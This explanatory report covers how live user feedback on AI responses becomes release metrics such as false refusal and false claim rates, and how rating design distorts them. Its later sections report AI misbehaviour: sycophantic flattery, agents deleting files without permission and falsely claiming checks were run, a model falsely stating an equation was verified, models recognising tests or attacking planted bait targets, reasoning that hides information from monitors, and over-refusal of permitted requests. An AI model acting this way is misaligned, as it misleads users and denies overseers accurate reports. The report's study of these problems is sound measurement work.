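# Collecting live user feedback on AI responses and tracking alignment metrics across releases

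## What live feedback is and how it becomes a metric

Live feedback is the judgements and reactions that people give while they use an AI model, or soon after. The best-known form is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's response. Companies count these judgements to see how people receive a new version of a model, and public websites collect them to rank models from different companies.

Both kinds of count are also evidence about alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as intended. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is mostly evidence about helpfulness, because people can usually tell whether they got what they asked for but often can't tell whether a confident sentence is true, and some harms affect people other than the user.

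Suppose a job applicant pastes a cover letter into a chatbot and asks whether the letter is ready to send. The chatbot replies that it is twice as long as it should be and mostly repeats the CV, and the applicant presses thumbs-down.

### From the click to the chart

That press is explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement. The applicant might instead have rephrased the question, pressed the button that generates a new answer, or said thank you and left. A judgement that analysts infer from behaviour like this is implicit feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists several such signals, including whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. The line between the two kinds is not always clear. The paper also classes a heart emoji as implicit, although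 the user has to press and hold a message to leave one.

Software stores the click as an event, one row in a log. A "down" is of little use on its own, so the row also has to identify the model version, the response and the time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a public log with fuller rows. For each vote, the log records which two models competed, the verdict, the time and a scrambled code for the voter. It also records the prompt's language, the length of the conversation and its messages, and whether code, mathematics or a refusal came up. It holds no prompts or answers, so nobody could use it alone to reread the cover letter and check whether the criticism was fair.

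The row then joins a sample that usually covers only a small share of responses. At Meta, users leave a heart on about 0.1% of the model's messages. The sample is used to represent everyone who read a response, but the few who react may differ from those who don't.

The score is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up. If the chatbot gives a million responses in a week and users rate 10,000 of them, the rating rate is 1%. If 7,900 of those ratings are thumbs-up, the thumbs-up share is 79%. The applicant's click has moved it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The choice of denominator can determine whether the score rises or falls. Suppose the designers enlarge the buttons but the model stays the same. Users might then rate 20,000 of the next week's million responses, giving 15,000 of them a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up share of ratings would fall to 75%, while the share of all responses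 that earned a thumbs-up would nearly double, from 0.79% to 1.5%.

A release chart plots the score for each successive release. A release is a model version as users encounter it, including its settings and its system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before every conversation). Changing only the system prompt still creates a new release.

A single point on such a chart means little without another to compare it with. Comparing it with last month's score can mislead, because different people were asking different questions then. In an A/B test, the company avoids this problem by randomly assigning users to the old or the new version over the same period, so that apart from chance the two groups differ only in the version they use. Han and colleagues ran an A/B test with three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

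Two other tools need no live users during testing. In an offline evaluation, each version answers a fixed set of prompts, and people or software grade the answers. A reward model is trained on past human judgements to predict new ones, so it can score a response that nobody has rated. Meta's reward model takes up to ten turns of a conversation, the latest prompt and the response, and estimates the probability that the response will get a heart.

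Someone then has to decide whether to release the new model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before a ChatGPT update. The company runs offline evaluations, has experienced staff talk with the model, and tests its safety. It then gives the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. By this stage, the applicant's click is a tiny part of a percentage, and nobody can tell from that percentage whether the letter really was too long.

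### Absolute and relative verdicts

The applicant's thumb rating is an absolute verdict, because they judged the response against their own idea of a good answer. If the chatbot had shown two reviews of the letter and asked which was better, the applicant would have given a relative verdict.

Chen and colleagues give a small model that shows why the difference matters. Let *a* and *b* be the quality of two answers as the voter perceives them, and let *r* be the lowest quality that the voter will put up with. If max(*a*, *b*) < *r*, even the better answer falls short and the voter rejects the pair; otherwise the better answer wins. The standard *r* decides whether the voter rejects the pair, but it plays no part in which answer is better. If the applicant grows more demanding, *r* goes up and rejections become more common, while the order of the two answers can stay exactly as it was. (It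 need not stay so across many votes, as Chen and colleagues note, because a higher standard also changes which pairs get a winner at all.)

A relative verdict doesn't guarantee that either answer was acceptable, because the better of two useless reviews still wins.

### From paid annotators to the public

At first, the people who gave these verdicts were paid. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task, showed them pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games, and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model on the contractors' choices, then trained the software agent to score well on that model. This method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

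By 2022 Ouyang and colleagues had applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with far more supervision of the annotators. They hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the contractors had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted, a problem that no guideline could fix. For example, an annotator can see that a review of a cover letter is clear and polite, but wouldn't know that the employer had asked the applicant for two full pages.

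OpenAI collected feedback from both paid trainers and users for ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022. The trainers ranked answers for the reward model, while OpenAI (2022) asked the public to report problematic outputs through the interface and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for feedback. Users know what they meant to ask, but they follow no guidelines, and Han and colleagues describe their feedback as sparse, binary and occasionally adversarial.

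Public voting sites went further and had visitors do the whole evaluation. The main one is Chatbot Arena, which the university research group LMSYS opened in spring 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported 4,700 valid votes on nine models after about a week. The site is now a company called Arena, which says it had passed 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users by June 2026.

A visitor to the site types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. The version that Chen and colleagues studied, from 2023 and 2024, had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, voting still followed this order in November 2026, and the site drew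 new models for the next response after each vote.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site asks visitors to pick the better of two answers, which requires no rubric, because it is hard to get so many people to grade by the same one. To keep the votes blind, the researchers remove conversations in which a model or company name appears. They also pair models of similar strength more often than random pairing would, because the order of those models is least certain. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins and losses into one strength score per model, which Arena publishes with a confidence interval and vote count.

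Three of Arena's four buttons record relative verdicts, and the fourth, "Both are bad," records an absolute one. Arena's log is unusually useful because, over many votes, it comes to contain both kinds of verdict on the same pairs of models.

### Measuring a model and training it

A company can use live feedback in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can measure how people receive a finished model by looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It can also train the model on the feedback so that it more often gives the kinds of responses people liked.

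Meta built one reward model both to measure chatbot versions and to train them. To test it as a measure, Han and colleagues had ten successive versions of the chatbot answer a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, scored the answers with the reward model, and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts it had produced in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, but Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly to earn hearts. When it did, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them from users, while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Over-optimisation also led the chatbot to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

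The reward model still predicted hearts, but a heart had become a weaker sign of a good response. Before a model is trained to earn hearts, they carry information because users tend to leave them on responses they found good. Training then reinforces whatever earns a heart, and a warm goodbye is easier to produce than better help. With the cover letter, a model trained on applicants' thumbs might learn to give sounder advice or to praise every letter, and the thumbs-up share would rise either way. OpenAI ran into something close to this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs. The update had done well in A/B tests but turned out to be markedly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of their interests.

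Public votes also serve both uses. Arena's *How It Works* states that votes shape the leaderboards and that the site shares some of the feedback with developers. Arena also explains that companies can enter unreleased variants under codenames before they choose what to launch. In October 2026, Arena reported that a training method combining explicit scoring criteria with five million of its own preference votes had raised the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live leaderboard. The images may well be better, but the leaderboard cannot distinguish that from a closer fit to the tastes of Arena's visitors, because those visitors supplied both the training data and the test.

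Paid annotation partly solved this problem. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in training, then told their contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation because those mattered most to the researchers. A company can't direct users this way when they casually click thumbs up or down.

### When a change in ratings means a change in alignment

The main question for anyone who tracks releases through feedback is why a metric changed. If the thumbs-up share drops from 79% to 76% after a new release, the responses may be worse. They may also be more honest, because the model has stopped calling weak cover letters excellent. Many new users may have arrived with harder requests, or someone may have moved the feedback buttons.

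Or the same people may have become harder to please, and there is direct evidence of this. Chen and colleagues studied fourteen pairs of fixed model versions that Arena's visitors had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the larger set of unchanged pairs, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. An analyst who had only the absolute verdicts would have concluded that more than a dozen unchanged models were getting worse.

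Ratings can also hold steady while behaviour gets worse in ways that users do not notice. This error is harder to catch because the chart shows no change to investigate. Arena now publishes other measures alongside the preference votes. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that also takes factual accuracy into account, and in October it launched an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions of agentic work on real tasks. Arena found that alignment improved across generations of models, but even the leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not. Users who believe such a claim have good reason to give the response a thumbs-up.

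## Defining the alignment metrics before collecting anything

A company that wants to count how often its model falsely reports finished work has to define what counts as a false report before it looks at the ratings. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because its A/B test results were good. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

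By August, OpenAI had measured sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, states that sycophancy was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. With such a measurement in April, the company would have found it harder to overrule the testers' unease.

### From a behaviour to a number

An alignment metric starts as a sentence about behaviour, precise enough that two people reading the same response would usually agree whether it applies. "The model is honest" is too vague, but "The model does not call a cover letter ready to send when the letter has a serious fault" is precise enough. The observable sign of a violation is a response that approves the letter without mentioning a fault that a reviewer has marked as serious.

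The numerator counts responses with that sign, and the denominator should count only responses that could have shown it, which here are reviews of seriously flawed letters. Dividing by all responses would lower the rate whenever more people asked for recipes.

Population and time window need the same care. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model misbehaves in ChatGPT using only data from users who let the company use it to improve its models, and it excludes conversations with images. The estimate therefore misses people who opt out because they discuss private matters. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the failed update, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A team worried about flattery might therefore measure both the first and eighth weeks after a release.

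The last step is to set a threshold for the metric and decide what happens when the metric crosses it. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. That is a real change of policy, but OpenAI specified no values. People tend to find reasons to launch once they have seen encouraging results, and writing the value down beforehand makes this harder.

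Teams easily forget to include the grader, whether a person or a model, and its instructions in the metric's definition. A new grader can change the metric's value even when the model being evaluated stays the same.

### The false refusal rate

If a company wants its model to help with everything its policy allows, a false refusal is a response that withholds any of that help.

A yes-or-no refusal label poorly fits answers that help only in part. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, which help as far as is safe instead of either complying or refusing outright. A chemistry question, for example, might get a general explanation without quantities. Reviewers therefore need at least three labels (full help, partial help, none) and a rule for when partial help counts as a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also checks for excessive or judgmental caveats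 on harmless requests. These annoy users too, but they should be measured separately.

Suppose reviewers draw 20,000 requests at random from the first week of a release, counting each conversation once so that a user who retries isn't counted repeatedly. They find that the policy allows 19,600 of them and forbids 400. The model refuses 98 of the allowed requests, so the false refusal rate is 98/19,600, or 0.5%. It also refuses 300 of the forbidden requests.

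Another analyst might divide the 98 by all 398 refusals and report 25%. Suppose the next release treats allowed requests as before but refuses only 100 of the forbidden ones. The rate per allowed request stays at 0.5%, while the share of refusals that are false rises to 49%. The second measure makes the model look much more restrictive, even though it has become more permissive.

The model now fulfils 75% of forbidden requests, up from 25%. This is a serious change, and the false refusal rate does not measure it. That rate needs a guardrail metric beside it, one that must not get worse however the team's target metric changes. Here the guardrail is the share of forbidden requests the model fulfils. OpenAI plots both kinds of error on one chart in the GPT-6 Astra card.

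With samples of this size, two equally good releases will usually differ by chance by no more than about 0.14 percentage points, so a rise of 0.2 points is a sensible trigger for an investigation. The guardrail is much less certain because it rests on 400 requests, and an estimate of 25% could be off by about four points either way. Few users ask for forbidden things, so the team also needs an offline set of such requests.

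Reviewers can use thumbs-down ratings to find possible false refusals but not to confirm them, because users who asked for forbidden material will be just as annoyed. Graders can also misjudge responses. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's score for avoiding hateful content fell to 0.868 from its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policy permits such translations. A model that refused them would have scored higher on that test but turned away legitimate users.

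### The rate of false claims where users flagged an error

In the second example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a set of de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. Newer models answer the same prompts, and a grading model with web access checks their answers. OpenAI then reports the share of claims that contain an error and the share of responses with at least one error.

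Those two rates can change by very different amounts between releases. On user-flagged cases, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 10% and ten claims, that probability is 65%. If *p* falls by 23%, to 7.7%, but the response grows to twelve claims, it is still 62%. The error rate per claim matters to someone who wants one fact, but someone who will forward the whole answer to a client should care about the chance that it contains any error.

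(The 23% is itself ambiguous. Taken literally, it means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts were correct, since no share can rise above 100%. OpenAI may have meant that errors fell by 23%.)

A model can also make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. On SimpleQA, an offline test of short factual questions, the smaller GPT-5 reasoning model got 22% right and 26% wrong, while its predecessor o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The GPT-5 model made fewer errors mainly because it declined to answer far more often. That is probably an improvement, but a team tracking false claims should also track the share of questions answered as a guardrail metric.

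A "hallucination rate" also depends on its denominator. The Decoder reported a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 on the offline benchmark AA-Omniscience, against 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. As the newsletter writer karozieminski pointed out, this is how often the model made up an answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it didn't know the answer to. GPT-5.5 also got 57% of the questions right, the highest accuracy of any model, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%).

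User-flagged prompts capture only the errors that somebody noticed. They also favour new models, because each prompt was included after an older model failed on it. OpenAI acknowledges the same bias in another test, a set of attacks designed to break earlier models, and says it expects those models to score lower. Rerunning the old model on the flagged prompts removes its one-off mistakes from the comparison, but not the mistakes it makes every time. A set with equal numbers of flags from both models would be fairer.

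For these reasons the company warns that the rates don't describe ordinary use. The set is suited to the narrower task of checking whether a new release has fixed what people complained about. A similarly narrow threshold could block a launch if the new model repeats more of the flagged errors than the old one.

### What users can and cannot judge

How far ratings can support a metric depends on what the user is in a position to see.

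Users can see problems with tone, refusals and ignored instructions. If someone asks for 200 words and gets 600, they are the best judge of that failure, and a thumbs-down with a reason is good evidence. But few users rate responses, so measuring how common these problems are also requires running a classifier on a random sample of all responses. Tone needs another check because some users like flattery even when they notice it.

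Users can't always tell whether a response is accurate. A nurse may catch a wrong dose that her patient would miss. To measure accuracy across all users, OpenAI uses a grading model that looks up claims on the web. When people checked the same claims for GPT-5, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but inspecting disagreements can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed.

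Experts have to help define the metric when the right answer takes professional judgement. A person in crisis may be grateful for a response that a clinician would find alarming, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor guide. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on conversations with people in distress. After OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, the share of responses that fell short of the desired behaviour dropped by 65–80%.

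Other failures are invisible to the user. The GPT-5.6 card includes a summary from OpenAI's internal monitoring that describes the model editing a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. The user had no reason to doubt the sentence until they challenged it. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

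Researchers can measure concealment with tests in which they already know the truth. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images. Its older model o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning version did so 9% of the time. The rates were 61% and 11% when the browsing tools were broken, and 47% and 17% on coding tasks with an obstacle.

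The company also ran a monitor over conversations representative of real use. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and it flagged deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On labelled examples, 81% of what the monitor flagged was deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deception. The tests correctly showed that deception had fallen, but by design they overstated how common it is. Deception fell by 90% with missing images, 64% in coding and 56% in representative conversations, so a team that ran only the missing-image test would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

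OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these newest models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but on two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Harm to other people also doesn't show up in ratings, because the victim isn't in the conversation. A user who gets good help with planning an assault will be satisfied. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing to compare answers on such topics without knowing which model wrote them. They judged the new reasoning model safer than o3 in 65% of comparisons.

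### Which published figures form a series

Outsiders can't sample private conversations, so they depend largely on what companies publish to track trends. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots that encourage delusional beliefs, notes how little anyone knows about chatbot behaviour across hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to follow one metric even through a single company's releases.

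| Metric | Denominator | Published result | Comparable across releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in live A/B tests | Random sample of responses | GPT-4o to GPT-5: down 69% (free users), 75% (paid) | No, there is no absolute rate |
| Deception in representative conversations | Responses | o3: 4.8%; GPT-5 reasoning version: 2.1% | Only this pair |
| False claims on user-flagged prompts, everyday models | Claims; responses | GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant: 37.3% fewer false claims; GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol: error rates down about 60% | Same written definition in May and August 2026 |
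| False claims on user-flagged prompts, reasoning models | April 2026: claims and responses; from July: responses only | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5: 3% fewer responses with an error | Only the response-level rate continues |
| Harassment | Conversation turns | GPT-5.5: 56 per 100,000; GPT-5.6 Sol: 8.6 per 100,000 | No, the method changed |
| Avoiding hateful content, hard prompts | Test conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant: 0.827 in May 2026, 1.000 in August | No, the same model got both scores |

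The sycophancy result is the most direct live measurement in the table because it comes from a random sample of real traffic, not just from responses that people chose to rate. It agrees fairly well with an offline test, in which the score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the live grader detects flattery in the same way as the training grader, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to avoid what that grader detects. OpenAI reported only the relative fall for live traffic, so outsiders can't tell whether sycophancy went from 10% of responses to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

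The user-flagged series for everyday models comes closest to being continuous. The Verge (2026) reported the 37.3% fall from OpenAI's launch announcement, along with a 52.5% fall on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update, repeats the May definition. If the prompts and the grader stayed the same, the two results together would suggest that false claims on flagged prompts fell by about three-quarters. However, OpenAI says in the August card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable.

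In July, the company changed the second measure for its reasoning models. It now reports whether a response contains any error and whether the response repeats the specific error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors significantly less often, so it seems to have improved faster on those errors than on factual accuracy in general. In September, GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than Sol on errors overall and also repeated flagged errors less often. The October cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), still have a section on user-flagged cases.

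OpenAI says the harassment estimates in the two cards can't be compared, because it changed its procedure so much between them. In this procedure, which it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI takes past conversations with the current model, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and labels the results automatically. The harassment estimate is more than 80% lower in the later card, but when OpenAI put both models through the new procedure, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content from each.

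The scores for hateful content are just as hard to compare across cards. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant (0.827 against 0.904), although the difference was not statistically significant. In August, OpenAI reported 1.000 for both. The May card had also merged harassment into the category, and by September OpenAI had renamed the metric from "not unsafe" to "safe completion rate" and extended it to cover the model's actions as well as its words. It is safer to compare models within one card, where OpenAI has tested the old and new versions together.

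Even then, the choice of baseline matters. Aigazine reported from the GPT-5.2 card that 1.1% of claims were wrong with GPT-5's reasoning version, 1.5% with GPT-5.1's and 0.8% with GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 almost halved GPT-5.1's error rate, but about half of that improvement only reversed the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

### When models recognise tests

Offline tests fill many of the gaps that ratings leave, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this evaluation awareness among the limitations of the alignment tests in its GPT-6 Astra card.

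A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, and OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the same card. It uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test result's intended meaning.

A model that behaves better when it detects a test can create a false trend across releases. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't detect a test and in 1% when it does. If the first release detects 20% of tests, its measured rate is 8.2%. If the next release detects 90% and is otherwise identical, the measured rate drops to 1.9%, even though users get the same behaviour as before. Live measurement would show that nothing had changed for users, as long as the model doesn't mistake ordinary conversations for tests.

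A result from September shows how hard such changes are to interpret. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier, illegitimate target in the software running the test. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra could have learned not to cheat, or it could have recognised the target as bait. OpenAI says the zero rate does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

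Deployment simulation is a compromise because it tests an unreleased model on conversations that real people started. It works best for plain chat. For coding agents, OpenAI also has to simulate the replies of the tools the agent uses. When a judge model was asked to tell the genuine record from the simulated one, it was right 52.5% of the time for GPT-5.5, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and about 58% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched to a stronger judge in between, so the simulation may not have got worse, but a model that can spot the difference as a judge might also spot it while being tested.

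Live data can also be too sparse to settle a disagreement with offline tests. On simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly worse than the model it replaced, 0.901 against 0.967. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in its online experiments, so it launched the model and promised to investigate the gap. Both findings could be true. If bad responses occur in 0.03% of turns, 100,000 turns contain about 30, and a rise to 40 would be hard to tell from chance.

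Concealed failures are even harder to count in live use, because the monitors that look for them rely heavily on the model's written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how methods for auditing models, monitoring them and investigating incidents are likely to change. OpenAI has already found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the rate of flagged deception falls between those two models, part of the drop may be because the reasoning reveals less. To find out how much, a company would have to compare what the model told the user with the log of what it did.

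## Designing the buttons, questions and records

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Four of the five least experienced said they hadn't known they could give it feedback. The others mostly repeated the request, started a new chat or finished the job themselves, because explaining the problem took longer. A thumbs button makes feedback quicker without making the problem easier to explain.

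### What each control records

Response rates depend heavily on how the request fits into what people are already doing. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that works much like Arena. By February 2026 the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, or about four votes for every ten prompts. People go there to compare models, and they learn the models' names only after voting, which gives them a reason to vote. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, studied an online labour market where clients saw a rating form when they closed a job. Of the clients who reached the form, 88% submitted it at least once.

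Companies seldom publish rates for ordinary thumbs, so the table gives figures only where there are some.

| Control | What it measures | Effort | Rate | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Whether one response met the user's standard | One click | Rarely published | Very different faults all become the same "down" |
| Emoji reaction | Warmth or delight | One or two taps | 0.1% of messages (hearts at Meta) | A charming answer beats a useful one |
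| Graded scale | How good the response was | One click and some thought | 88% of clients on the labour market's form | Most answers pile up at the top |
| Side-by-side choice | Which answer is better | Reading two answers | About 4 votes per 10 prompts on compar:IA | A bad answer can win |
| "Both are bad" | Whether even the better answer fell short | Part of the same vote | 15.5% to 23.3% of votes on 14 pairs of Arena models | The vote no longer shows which answer was better |
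| Reason list | The type of fault | One more click | Rarely published | People pick the nearest reason on offer |
| Free text | The fault in the user's own words | A sentence or more | 3.9% of conversations in one ChatGPT dataset | Comments are too vague to act on |
| End-of-session survey | Overall satisfaction | One click and an interruption | Depends on how often the company asks | People who gave up have already left |
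| Delayed follow-up | Whether the answer held up | Remembering and replying | Rarely published | Few reply, and memories fade |

When a user presses the tie button, this is better evidence that the prompt was easy than that the two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena votes, in which 30–40% of the results were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but it made little difference how close the two models' scores were. Ratings also predicted later votes better, by 1–3% in relative terms, when ties were ignored in updating the models' scores.

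A reason list can separate faults that a thumbs-down lumps together, such as a false refusal and a factual error. But a fault that isn't on the list won't show up in the counts, so the list needs an "other" option with a comment box, and someone has to read the comments. These often don't help much. Sharma and colleagues cite WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, in which typical comments included "wrong" and "The flow is not natural".

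Sharma and colleagues tried to draw out better comments with an interface called FeedbackGPT. Users could highlight passages in green or red and comment on them, compare versions of an answer, or open a panel where the model asked questions to clarify a vague complaint. Twenty people did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, 91% of their corrective messages specified what to change, compared with 66% with ChatGPT. The FeedbackGPT messages were also more than twice as long, though some of the extra length may come from the highlighted passages, which the software added automatically.

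However, their comments were not significantly clearer, and participants rated their results and productivity about the same with both systems. Nine of the twenty still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them. Volunteers who have agreed to spend 20 minutes on a task will tolerate that burden more readily than someone who wants a recipe. It makes sense to offer such tools to people who have already pressed thumbs-down, and to leave the original click as it is.

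### The labels on a scale

Garg and Johari show how much answer options affect ratings. For 90 days in 2018, a labour market for freelancers added an optional question to its feedback form and randomly assigned clients to different versions. Two versions asked, "How would you rate this freelancer overall?" One offered the numbers 0 to 5, and the other offered six labels: Terrible, Mediocre, Good, Great, Phenomenal, and Best possible freelancer! The average rating was 4.59 with the numbers and 3.65 with the labels, with the labels also scored from 0 to 5. Clients chose the top option in 80.6% of numeric ratings, but in at most 35.8% of ratings in any version with labels.

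Lower scores are useful only if they carry more information, and these did. Clients who chose "Best Freelancer I've Hired", the top label in another version, rehired that freelancer at 1.56 times the average rehire rate, compared with 1.18 times for clients who gave 5 out of 5. Clients almost never rehired someone they had given less than 5, so the six-point scale worked much like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

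Other changes to the question had smaller effects. Telling clients that the answer wouldn't affect the freelancer's score barely changed the average (3.78 against 3.76). Shuffling the labels lowered it to 3.46, and clients tended to favour whichever option came first. A company that reorders its options between releases could easily mistake a shift of that size for a change in the model.

The effect may be smaller with chatbots, since some clients probably rate freelancers generously because their income depends on ratings. A team that wants to follow scores for years also needs to choose labels more carefully. "Best answer I've ever had from an assistant" would spread the ratings out at first, but as assistants improve, users would give that label to an equally good answer less and less often. Labels about the task, such as "I can use this as it is", should keep their meaning better, although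 users may attempt harder tasks over time.

### Rating and ranking the same answers

A graded scale and a side-by-side choice can disagree about which of two answers is better. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two methods using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model that is very weak by current standards. Annotators scored individual answers from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The rankings derived from the scores matched these choices for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

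That figure overstates the conflict. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% they picked opposite winners.

Much of this could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one annotator's rankings with the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, scores and rankings agreed 63.1% of the time. These results give little sign that changing the format added to the disagreement people already show within one format.

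The feedback format affected how large an improvement looked. Bansal and colleagues used feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo to train one reward model on scores and another on rankings. They had each reward model pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, then measured how often the chosen answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. When human judges compared answers side by side, the reward model trained on rankings raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When the judges scored answers one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on rankings and 5 for the one trained on scores. A team that switched from comparisons to scores between two releases could see most of an improvement disappear even if the model hadn't changed.

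One of their examples suggests why. Annotators who saw two answers together preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but those who scored the answers separately marked the dense one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

### When to ask, and about how much

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down given right after a response records a first impression, because the user hasn't yet run the code or sent the cover letter. One of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees described looking at the overall structure of an answer and making "more of a gut check". Asking later gives users time to discover errors, but some will have left by then. Several interviewees said they restarted the conversation or switched to another model when things went badly, so a survey at the end of a conversation would miss many of the worst ones. A follow-up days later could ask whether the employer replied,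 but the applicant may not remember which draft they sent.

It also matters whether users rate single responses or whole sessions. Ten of the 16 interviewees complained that chatbots lost track of the context, which is a fault of the whole conversation. Each response may look reasonable by itself while the chatbot drifts away from what the user wanted, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response is a poor way to record the problem. A session rating can capture the drift but can't show where it began. It can also hide a single serious failure, such as a deleted file, among twenty helpful responses.

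Anthropic asks users of Claude Code, its coding agent, "How is Claude doing this session?" (Anthropic, *Data usage*). The present tense suits a survey that appears before the user has finished. On Claude's Enterprise plan, administrators can also write their own short questions, which appear as a small card in the chat (Anthropic, *Create surveys for your organization*).

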